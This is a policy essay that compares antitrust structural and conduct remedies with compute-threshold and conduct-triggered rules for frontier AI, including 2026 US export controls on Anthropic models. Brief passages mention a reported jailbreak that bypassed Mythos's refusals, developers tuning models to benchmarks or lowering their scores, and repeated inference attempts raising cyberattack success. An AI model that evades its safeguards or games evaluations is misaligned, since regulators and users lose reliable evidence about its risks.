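# Structural and Conduct-Based Rules for Frontier AI: Evidence from Antitrust Remedies

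## Structural and conduct rules in antitrust and in AI law

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what firms may do to gain or keep power over a market. American antitrust began with the Sherman Act of 1890. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) now enforce it at the federal level. When an agency shows that a merger or a monopolist harms competition, the remedy can either change the firm's structure, typically by making it sell a business, or leave the firm whole and restrict its conduct. Courts and enforcers have argued over which to use for more than a century.

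Legislators face a seemingly similar choice over the most capable AI models. They can attach legal duties to a model's characteristics, such as the amount of computation used to train it, or to what developers and models do, such as engaging in an unsafe practice or causing an accident or other harm. The antitrust record should be informative because few fields of law have tried both approaches so often. But the choice in AI law resembles the one in antitrust less than the shared vocabulary suggests, which limits how much legislators can learn from that record.

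### How an antitrust case leads to a remedy

The Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so US antitrust agencies have to predict how a deal would affect competition. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the parties to certain large deals must notify the government and may not close until a waiting period, 30 days for most deals, has run out or the government has ended it early (FTC guide to merger review). Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* gives the lowest threshold for 2026 as a deal value of $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million in 2025. The FTC (2023) said in a proposed rule that the wait lets the agencies go to court before a merger causes harm, or before the two businesses are so integrated that nobody can restore the earlier state of competition. Lawyers call action before harm occurs ex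 ante, and action afterwards ex post.

An agency that objects to a merger can only sue to block it, as the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2025), wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*. By September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC had moved all its merger challenges to the federal courts. If a merger produces a market share above 30% and a significant rise in concentration, these courts presume it unlawful, and the merging firms have to show otherwise. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) traces this presumption to a 1963 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The agencies wrote the 30% figure into their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which still shape their reviews, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes.

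Many merger disputes never reach judgment. A lawsuit can occupy the agency's staff for six to eight months or longer, and an injunction stops the beneficial parts of a deal along with the harmful ones. So the parties offer to change the deal, and if the agency accepts, antitrust lawyers call the settlement a remedy. In Justice Department cases it is usually a consent decree, which a court enters as a binding order and can later enforce or modify. The FTC has its own version, the consent order. If the agency rejects the offer, the parties can still put it before the judge, which is known as "litigating the fix". The judge then has to predict the effects of both the merger and the proposed fix. *Eleventh-Hour Antitrust Remedy Proposals and Litigating the Fix* (Ferguson, 2026) lists some of what the second prediction involves, including whether the buyer of a divested business can compete and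 whether a court can administer a promise about behaviour.

A monopoly case concerns the past conduct of a firm that already dominates its market and, the enforcer alleges, won or kept that position unlawfully. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a federal court rules on liability first and on the remedy later. In the Google Search case, the liability ruling came in August 2024 and the remedy decision in September 2025. The European Union calls the offence abuse of dominance, and the European Commission decides such cases itself, subject to appeal. The OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022) describes two ways such cases can end. In a prohibition decision, the authority confirms the abuse and may impose a fine and remedies. In a commitment decision, it makes the firm's own offers binding and closes the investigation without finding an infringement. Settlements or commitments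 featured in 21.7% of abuse cases between 2015 and 2020 across the jurisdictions the OECD compared, and in 40.7% of those in OECD countries.

A merger remedy has to preserve competition that the deal would otherwise remove. A remedy in a monopoly case has to stop the abusive conduct and prevent a repeat, and it may also have to undo the damage, as a later OECD paper explains. Undoing the damage is often the hardest part, because rivals who left the market years ago do not come back when the abuse stops.

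### What each kind of remedy does to a firm

A structural remedy changes who owns which assets. It is usually a divestiture, the ordered sale or spin-off of a business or a set of assets. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the engineering-software makers Synopsys and Ansys had to sell three overlapping product lines to Keysight Technologies to complete their $35 billion merger. A breakup applies the same idea to a whole company. A conduct remedy, also called a behavioural remedy, governs the firm's behaviour without changing ownership. *The Proper Scope of Antitrust* (Bougette and Marty, 2025) gives the example of the European Commission's 2017 requirement that Google treat rival comparison-shopping services equally with its own. Some conduct remedies only prohibit certain behaviour, while others require the firm to do something, such as supply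 a competitor, change its contracts or run a compliance programme.

The standard case for structural remedies is that they remove the incentive for misconduct. Suppose a company owns the only railway in a region and also runs trains on it against competitors. It can give competitors the worst time slots, which sends passengers to its own trains and earns it an extra profit, G. If a regulator forbids this, discrimination becomes unprofitable only when p × F is larger than G, where p is the chance that the regulator catches a breach and F is what the breach then costs the company. The ban doesn't change G, and because p depends on inspection, someone has to keep inspecting for as long as the ban lasts. If the regulator instead makes the company sell its trains, G falls to roughly zero, because the track owner no longer gains when a train operator loses passengers, and there is much less to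 inspect.

The OECD makes this argument more generally. A divestiture removes both the ability and the incentive to exclude rivals, while a conduct remedy requires a firm to act against its own interest and so gives it a reason for circumvention, which means keeping to the letter of the order while defeating its purpose. The firm also knows its own business better than the authority does, and can use that advantage when negotiating the terms. Ferguson's 2025 statement adds the concern that conduct remedies can turn an agency into the permanent monitor of a few individual firms. Courts have also doubted conduct remedies. In a publishing merger case that Ferguson cites, the chief executive of Penguin Random House proposed an internal bidding process as a remedy, and the judge dismissed it as an "unenforceable promise".

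Official American policy on mergers follows this reasoning. In 2020 the Justice Department called structural remedies "clean and certain". It allowed conduct remedies only to support a divestiture, or on their own where a divestiture would destroy significant efficiencies, the conduct remedy would completely cure the harm, and the department could enforce it. The FTC's present leadership also disfavours conduct remedies. In 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division praised structural relief for sparing everyone "costly monitorship" (quoted in Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026, *Merger Control 2026*).

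Europe is less consistent. According to OECD figures, more than 80% of the mergers that the EU cleared with conditions involved a structural remedy, yet conduct remedies predominate in abuse cases. *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* (2020) finds this contrast surprising. It arises partly because the EU's antitrust procedure rules allow the Commission to impose a structural remedy for an infringement only if no equally effective conduct remedy exists, or if the conduct remedy would burden the firm more. Merging parties, by contrast, volunteer divestitures because they want the deal. American practice in monopoly cases also departs from the doctrine more than the policy documents imply. In both the Microsoft and Google Search cases, the government sought a structural remedy, but the litigation ended in conduct orders.

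The claim that structural remedies need less supervision is weaker than the claim about incentives. Bougette and Marty compare structural remedies to surgery and conduct remedies to medical treatment, but they note that surgery also needs aftercare, with considerable monitoring and often a good deal of litigation. The breakup of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, brought a decade of judicial oversight. Even the fairly simple Synopsys order included a monitor, and a trustee to make the sales if the companies failed to, according to the FTC. A divestiture can also destroy economies of scale, the new business may not survive on its own, and sometimes no suitable buyer exists. Ferguson would ordinarily accept a divestiture only if the package is close to a standalone business, includes everything needed to run it, leaves few ties to the seller and goes to a buyer with money and experience.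 A structural remedy therefore moves much of the enforcer's work to the beginning but seldom eliminates it.

Many remedies combine structural and conduct terms. Lawyers call them hybrids, and Wilson, in a post for the Kluwer competition law blog, describes the line between the categories as somewhat blurred. Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly January 2026* (2026) describes two recent American cases. In December 2025 the FTC let Boeing buy its supplier Spirit on condition that it divest several Spirit assets and that the parties provide services and manufacturing assistance to competitors. Six months earlier the Justice Department had accepted a divestiture paired with a software licence. The conduct terms in such packages are often meant to keep the divested business viable while it becomes established. A hybrid can also hold the structural remedy in reserve. In the Google Search case, the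 Justice Department asked for a possible sale of the Android operating system in case conduct obligations proved insufficient.

### Frontier models and what brings a rule into play

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes training data. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing systems. Because what counts as frontier AI under this definition changes as the technology advances, the definition suits researchers better than legislators, who need something that a company can measure and a regulator can check.

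The most common choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It measures a quantity of work and should not be confused with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of scale: one Nvidia A100 processor, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. (Real chips run below their rated speed, so real training takes longer.)

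Governments have used those two totals as compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it would grow tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about twenty months. Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run, while a recital of the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

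A compute total is one example of a trigger, the fact that brings a legal duty into play. AI rules fall into three groups according to their trigger:

- A model-keyed rule depends on a property of the model: its training compute, its capability class or its name.
- A conduct-triggered rule depends on an observed act, incident or harm, whatever model was involved.
- A company-keyed rule depends on a property of the developer, such as its revenue or its research spending.

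*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a related scheme of model-based, use-based and entity-based regulation, and argues for the entity-based kind. Its use-based category is broader than a conduct trigger, because a law on AI in hiring, for example, binds an employer from the first day of use, before anything has gone wrong. The paper's distinction between a rule's trigger and its substance is more useful for a comparison with antitrust. A statute could cover companies based on their spending but impose duties about particular models, or cover models based on their compute but impose duties about how the whole company handles secrets and insiders.

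A law can word a duty broadly or precisely, whatever triggers it. It can require that systems be "safe and secure" or prescribe a particular test, and Schuett and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum between principles and rules.

### Where the analogy is loose

In antitrust, "structural" describes a firm's obligation to give something up. A model-keyed AI rule is structural only in the sense that its trigger depends on what a thing is instead of what someone did. A compute threshold determines whom the law covers, while a divestiture determines what happens to a particular firm that already answers to an enforcer or a court.

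A compute threshold is more like the thresholds that antitrust applies earlier in a case. Under the HSR filing threshold, a company that signs a $200 million merger agreement may have to file papers and wait. The filing doesn't imply that the deal is unlawful, and its main purpose is to let the agencies see the deal in time. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work the same way, as an "initial filter" that helps regulators decide where to look, with closer evaluation determining which safeguards a model needs. The 30% presumption goes further, since crossing it changes what a court will believe until the firm proves otherwise. The AI Act's threshold combines features of both, because it triggers a notification and creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer may contest.

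The comparison makes the compute threshold look slightly better than it is. Market share is a fairly close proxy for market power, the concern of antitrust law, while training compute is a looser proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour its use, call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

Sorting the rules separately by trigger and by obligation shows the mismatch. In the table, "status" means a standing property such as size, market share or training compute.

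| Trigger | Structural obligation | Behavioural obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Antitrust: competing companies above a size threshold may not share directors. AI: no example in force. | Antitrust: parties to a deal above the HSR threshold must notify and wait. AI: developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them and mitigate risks under the EU AI Act. |
| Observed conduct | Antitrust: the breakup of AT&T in 1984, after a monopoly suit. AI: no example in force. | Antitrust: the 2017 order that Google treat rival shopping services equally. AI: developers must report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. |

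Some of these entries fit their cells only loosely. The ban on shared directors separates control of two companies but moves no assets, so it is structural only in a broad sense. Under the 2026 figures in Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases*, it applies to companies with more than about $54.4 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, subject to a further test of competing sales. A merger divestiture such as the one in Synopsys falls between the rows. It responds to an act, the proposed transaction, but the companies had not abused anything, and the objection concerned the market position they would have held afterwards.

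The California entry also needs a qualification. Under the statute, a "critical safety incident" triggers a duty to report to the state, but only for frontier developers, so a status test comes first. For a trigger that depends only on conduct, one has to look to general law. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that identity fraud is already illegal, and this is true whatever model the fraudster used.

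One current practice fits neither row. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Holding back a release is a behavioural obligation, but because the criteria are unspecified, nobody outside government can tell whether a model's properties or a developer's conduct triggers it.

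Both AI entries in the structural column are empty, which limits what each side can borrow from antitrust. Supporters of compute thresholds cannot claim the chief advantage of a breakup. Once a threshold has picked out a model, the developer must test, document, secure and report, and these are all duties of conduct. The developer still has the same commercial reasons to hurry, and somebody has to check that it complies. A model-keyed statute is therefore much like a conduct decree, whatever its trigger. It may even require less than a decree does. None of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

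Antitrust remedies can also fit the problem more closely than frontier AI statutes can. An antitrust remedy addresses a specific harm, actual or predicted, from a particular firm, and the principle of proportionality limits the remedy to what that harm requires. A frontier AI statute binds a whole class of developers before anyone has shown that any of them did something wrong, so its drafters have to guess how well its obligations will fit the problem.

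It is unclear what a structural remedy for AI risk would be. A railway that owns both the tracks and the trains has a motive to mistreat rival train operators, and making it sell the trains removes that motive. An AI developer's motive for skimping on safety tests comes from competition with other developers and from the fact that outsiders would bear much of the harm. Splitting the developer in two would leave both companies with that motive and add another competitor.

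## The case for rules keyed to the model

Supporters of rules keyed to the model want the law to single out a small number of models while there is still time to test them. At that stage, regulators have little to go on except the model itself. A regulator that waits for an accident finds out only then which model was dangerous, and no fine or damages award could repair the accidents that most worry these supporters. Such rules do not change a developer's commercial reasons to hurry, and their supporters rarely claim that they do.

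### Why supporters start with compute

Belfield concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that tying scrutiny to specific capabilities and risks would be more direct. But people often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. Belfield adds that, until recently, governments heard about a new cutting-edge model when its developer announced it, unless the developer chose to tell them sooner.

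Training compute is known earlier. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so the developer works out the total in advance to plan its budget. A recital in the EU AI Act notes that developers allocate computing resources up front and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the Act's compute threshold. The Act therefore requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day they learn that it will.

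Heim and Koessler also prefer compute to other measures because it is easy to calculate and outsiders can check it. A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to reduce without weakening the model. A developer could probably lower a model's score on a benchmark without changing the model much, but with a given design and training method, less compute means a worse model. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. But Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, expected strict duties above a compute line to encourage creative accounting to stay below it.

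The most contested reason is that compute tracks risk. According to this argument, more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute and loss, which they call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

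Each link is loose. Performance on some tasks has fallen as models grew, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well everyone else can defend. Losses of this kind compound: if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two ends would be only about 0.5. (The 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate.)

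Heim and Koessler accept this and conclude that a crude measure should trigger cheap and provisional requirements, such as notification and testing, while expensive or permanent ones should wait for a better measure. If a compute total triggers precautions and tests then show that they were unnecessary, the law should let the developer drop them. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

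Compute is also roughly proportional to cost, so a high compute threshold should spare small developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rather low rental price. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

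But a fixed compute threshold protects small companies less each year. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. On that trend, the $7 million training run would cost about half as much by 2026. This is one argument for adding a test of the developer's size, as the American states have done.

### Why a penalty afterwards may not be enough

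The economic argument for acting early concerns companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by d. If the disaster would do harm worth H, society gains from the precaution whenever c is less than d × H. A company that expects only to pay damages afterwards instead compares c with d × A, where A is the most a court could ever collect from it.

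If a disaster would cost $500 billion and a court could collect only $50 billion from the company responsible, a testing programme that lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company. If the programme costs $200 million, a company that considers only its own liability will skip it. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the company can't pay more. A duty to test before release avoids this problem if somebody enforces it.

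The argument works only where H is larger than A, or where money cannot compensate the victims at all. It gives little support for using rules keyed to the model against ordinary fraud or bad advice, where a large developer can pay for the harm. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept this limit. Heim and Koessler write that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would leave discrimination in hiring to rules about how employers use AI, and copyright to rules that bind every general-purpose model. They also would not apply a compute threshold to liability or criminal law.

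An early duty also has to begin before public release. If the law requires testing only at release, a developer can run a dangerous model inside the company for months beforehand, and thieves can take it during that time. Because developers can estimate compute before training, a law with a compute threshold can require strong security from the first day of the run. For similar reasons, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal duties cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

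### What the EU and the states count

The EU sorts models in two steps. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, as Rijo explains, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video. A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test for systemic risk is therefore capability, and training compute is evidence of it. A recital describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability.

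This design lets coverage move in both directions. A developer above the line can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
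- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach, including its number of registered users, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

The American state laws are more mechanical. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model suited to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the others have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute threshold and revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also combines a 10^26 threshold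 with a revenue test.

The California legislature knew it was leaving some models out. Its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. Leaving them out makes more sense given that the states mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can keep up with. Heim and Koessler's principle supports much the same conclusion, since the trigger is crude and the duties are fairly light.

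The laws also have to specify which computation counts. Heim and Koessler leave out everything after pre-training, the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, excluding one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune models many times, so constant recounting would be a burden. But these figures date from 2024, and leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. SB 53 counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which now looks like the better choice. The EU recital also counts the generation of synthetic data.

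For most current models a rule of thumb gives the size of the main run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run, and N is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

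A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This training compute is 2.4 times the EU threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. It is only about a quarter of the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, so the model is not a frontier model in those states. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train on about 83 trillion tokens, or add later training stages that together use more than three times as much compute as the main run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for the main run would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

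Whether a model crosses the EU threshold can depend on how compute is counted. Suppose the same model trains on only 7.5 trillion tokens, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Suppose also that the developer used another model of the same size to write 3 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes only the first step of the calculation, about 2N operations per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU total becomes 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Under Heim and Koessler's count, the model would stay below the threshold, although it is equally dangerous either way.

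### Rules keyed to measured capability

A regulator could instead base its rules on what the model can do. The developers' own safety frameworks already work this way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, uses AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, each with a matching tier of security.

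The procedure is similar at all three companies. According to Rijo, the developer tests whether a model gives meaningful help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and compares the results with the thresholds in its framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as High in biology. It also reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) with partners including the American and British government testing institutes.

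A capability class measures danger much more directly than a compute total does. In 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, which nobody could have learned from a count of operations. But 5,000 hours of testing is far more work than calculating a compute total, and it can't begin until the model exists. Benchmarks also go out of date, and developers can tune models to them. The companies themselves wrote the thresholds for the existing classes, and ARI complains that they can revise their commitments at will.

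A legislature writing its own capability threshold has to choose between a moving one and a fixed one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a moving threshold, which counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. No regulator has to update this definition, but a model drops out of it once a better one has been in wide use for a year, even if the first is no less dangerous than before. A fixed threshold based on risk would keep such models in, but over time it would cover more and more systems that are not at the frontier. Toner and Fist thought the moving version more feasible, because they saw uncertainty about new models as the main reason for regulating them. That seems right for a duty to test and report, but it is less convincing for a duty to secure a model against theft, since a stolen model may still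 be dangerous when it is no longer new.

The US government has since adopted its own capability threshold, but only for cybersecurity. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs agencies to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a test a sturdier foundation than the 2023 Biden order's reliance on compute, because the test can measure when a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

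There are decent reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to pass a public one and attackers could learn from it. But secrecy means a developer cannot work out for itself whether the order covers its model, and must use the order's procedure to ask. The designation would also miss a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

Most supporters of model-keyed rules would therefore use compute first, as Heim and Koessler's initial filter, and then capability tests. ARI would have a federal law start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, combined with a test of the developer's training budget. The regulator would then adopt a capability definition once the government's testers can supply a workable one.

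### Decisions about named models

A government can also decide about one model at a time, without a general definition, as the US government did several times in 2026. Anthropic showed Mythos to a limited group of partners in April, and that spring the White House opposed the company's plan to let about 70 more organisations use it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June order invited developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order described this as voluntary and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance.

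Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the letter placed two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls covering every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

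| Date (2026) | Model | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Commerce Department required licences for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic withdrew both models | Export controls |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | Government allowed access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Partial lifting of the export controls |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | OpenAI limited its launch to a small group of partners | Government request |
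| July 8 | GPT-5.6 | Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch | No formal approval procedure |

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with a foreign national in the United States. Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known use of these powers for such a purpose. Congress gave the department its export powers by statute but has never passed a law that expressly lets the executive branch decide when a company may release an AI model.

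Officials' reasons had as much to do with conduct as with the models. One told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its built-in refusals) and after the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic apparently disagreed with the government about which model was at issue. It described the problem as a narrow one affecting Fable 5's safeguards and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

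The directive named two models, but it resulted from a reported security failure and a company's refusal to wait. This makes it an awkward example of a rule keyed to the model. Another developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not tell from the directive whether to build a less capable model or be more accommodating to officials.

The OpenAI case involved no order. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, but objected to such a process as a long-term default. Fable 5 was still under restriction that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat, and that participation was voluntary "in name only". The White House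 disputes this kind of description, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Just Security argues that mandatory preclearance would need either an existing statute, which the June order does not invoke, or a new one. Without that authority, it argues, courts would quickly stop the requirement. If a company instead agrees to a request, a court has very little to review.

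The government finished its voluntary framework at the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is hard to reconcile with a pure capability test, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after people have copied it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.) ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria is therefore accurate for the public,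 though participating companies may know more.

Even critics of these decisions see a use for the underlying power. A government may learn of a specific danger that no general threshold covers, and an order about one model is faster than a new rule and does not affect other developers. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and judicial review. ARI's more detailed version would let a senior official halt the development or use of a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

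Merger review already has safeguards of this sort, since the antitrust agencies publish their guidelines and must persuade a judge before they can block a deal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to withdraw its models before any court had looked at the government's reasons.

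## The case for rules triggered by conduct and harm

Critics of compute thresholds would attach duties and penalties to conduct, whatever model is involved. They argue that people come to harm when a developer skips a test, a company connects an unreliable model to something important, or a criminal uses a model, and that the model's size is weak evidence of any of this. Much existing law already applies to conduct, and it binds a start-up with one small model as firmly as it binds OpenAI.

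### What a compute threshold misses

The best-known technical critique is a 2024 essay by Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere at the time. Her central objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds written into law are likely to fail.

One reason is that a model can become more capable after training ends. Users can buy more inference compute, which is the computing a finished model uses to answer requests. They can then, for example, have the model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If 1% of a model's attempts at a cyberattack work, and the user can tell which ones, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. The model's legal status stays the same because its training compute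 has not changed.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra inference compute threatens the whole approach of using compute thresholds, because it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. Adding inference compute to the total would create a new problem, since the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper accepts, however, that the gains tend to flatten out, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it.

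Developers can also reuse training that someone else paid for. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one, which can give the small model comparable abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning adds so little compute that it will rarely push a model over a threshold, even where the law counts that compute.

Better methods have a similar effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, which, taken literally, is a fivefold gain. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year would take 2 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and 4 × 10^24 the year after, below the EU's too. Reasoning models rely on heavy reinforcement learning after the main training run, and Ball adds that many thresholds drafted before these models arrived would have missed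 them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a less technical version of the argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

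But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which has its own compute threshold. The veto message is therefore better evidence against strict duties above a compute threshold than against compute thresholds in general.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds much as Heim and Koessler do, arguing that a crude trigger does little damage if developers only have to register their systems. This answers only half of Newsom's complaint, because registering large models does nothing about dangerous small ones. Legislators can add lower thresholds for particular kinds of model, but only if they know in advance which kinds are dangerous. The 2023 US executive order, for example, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

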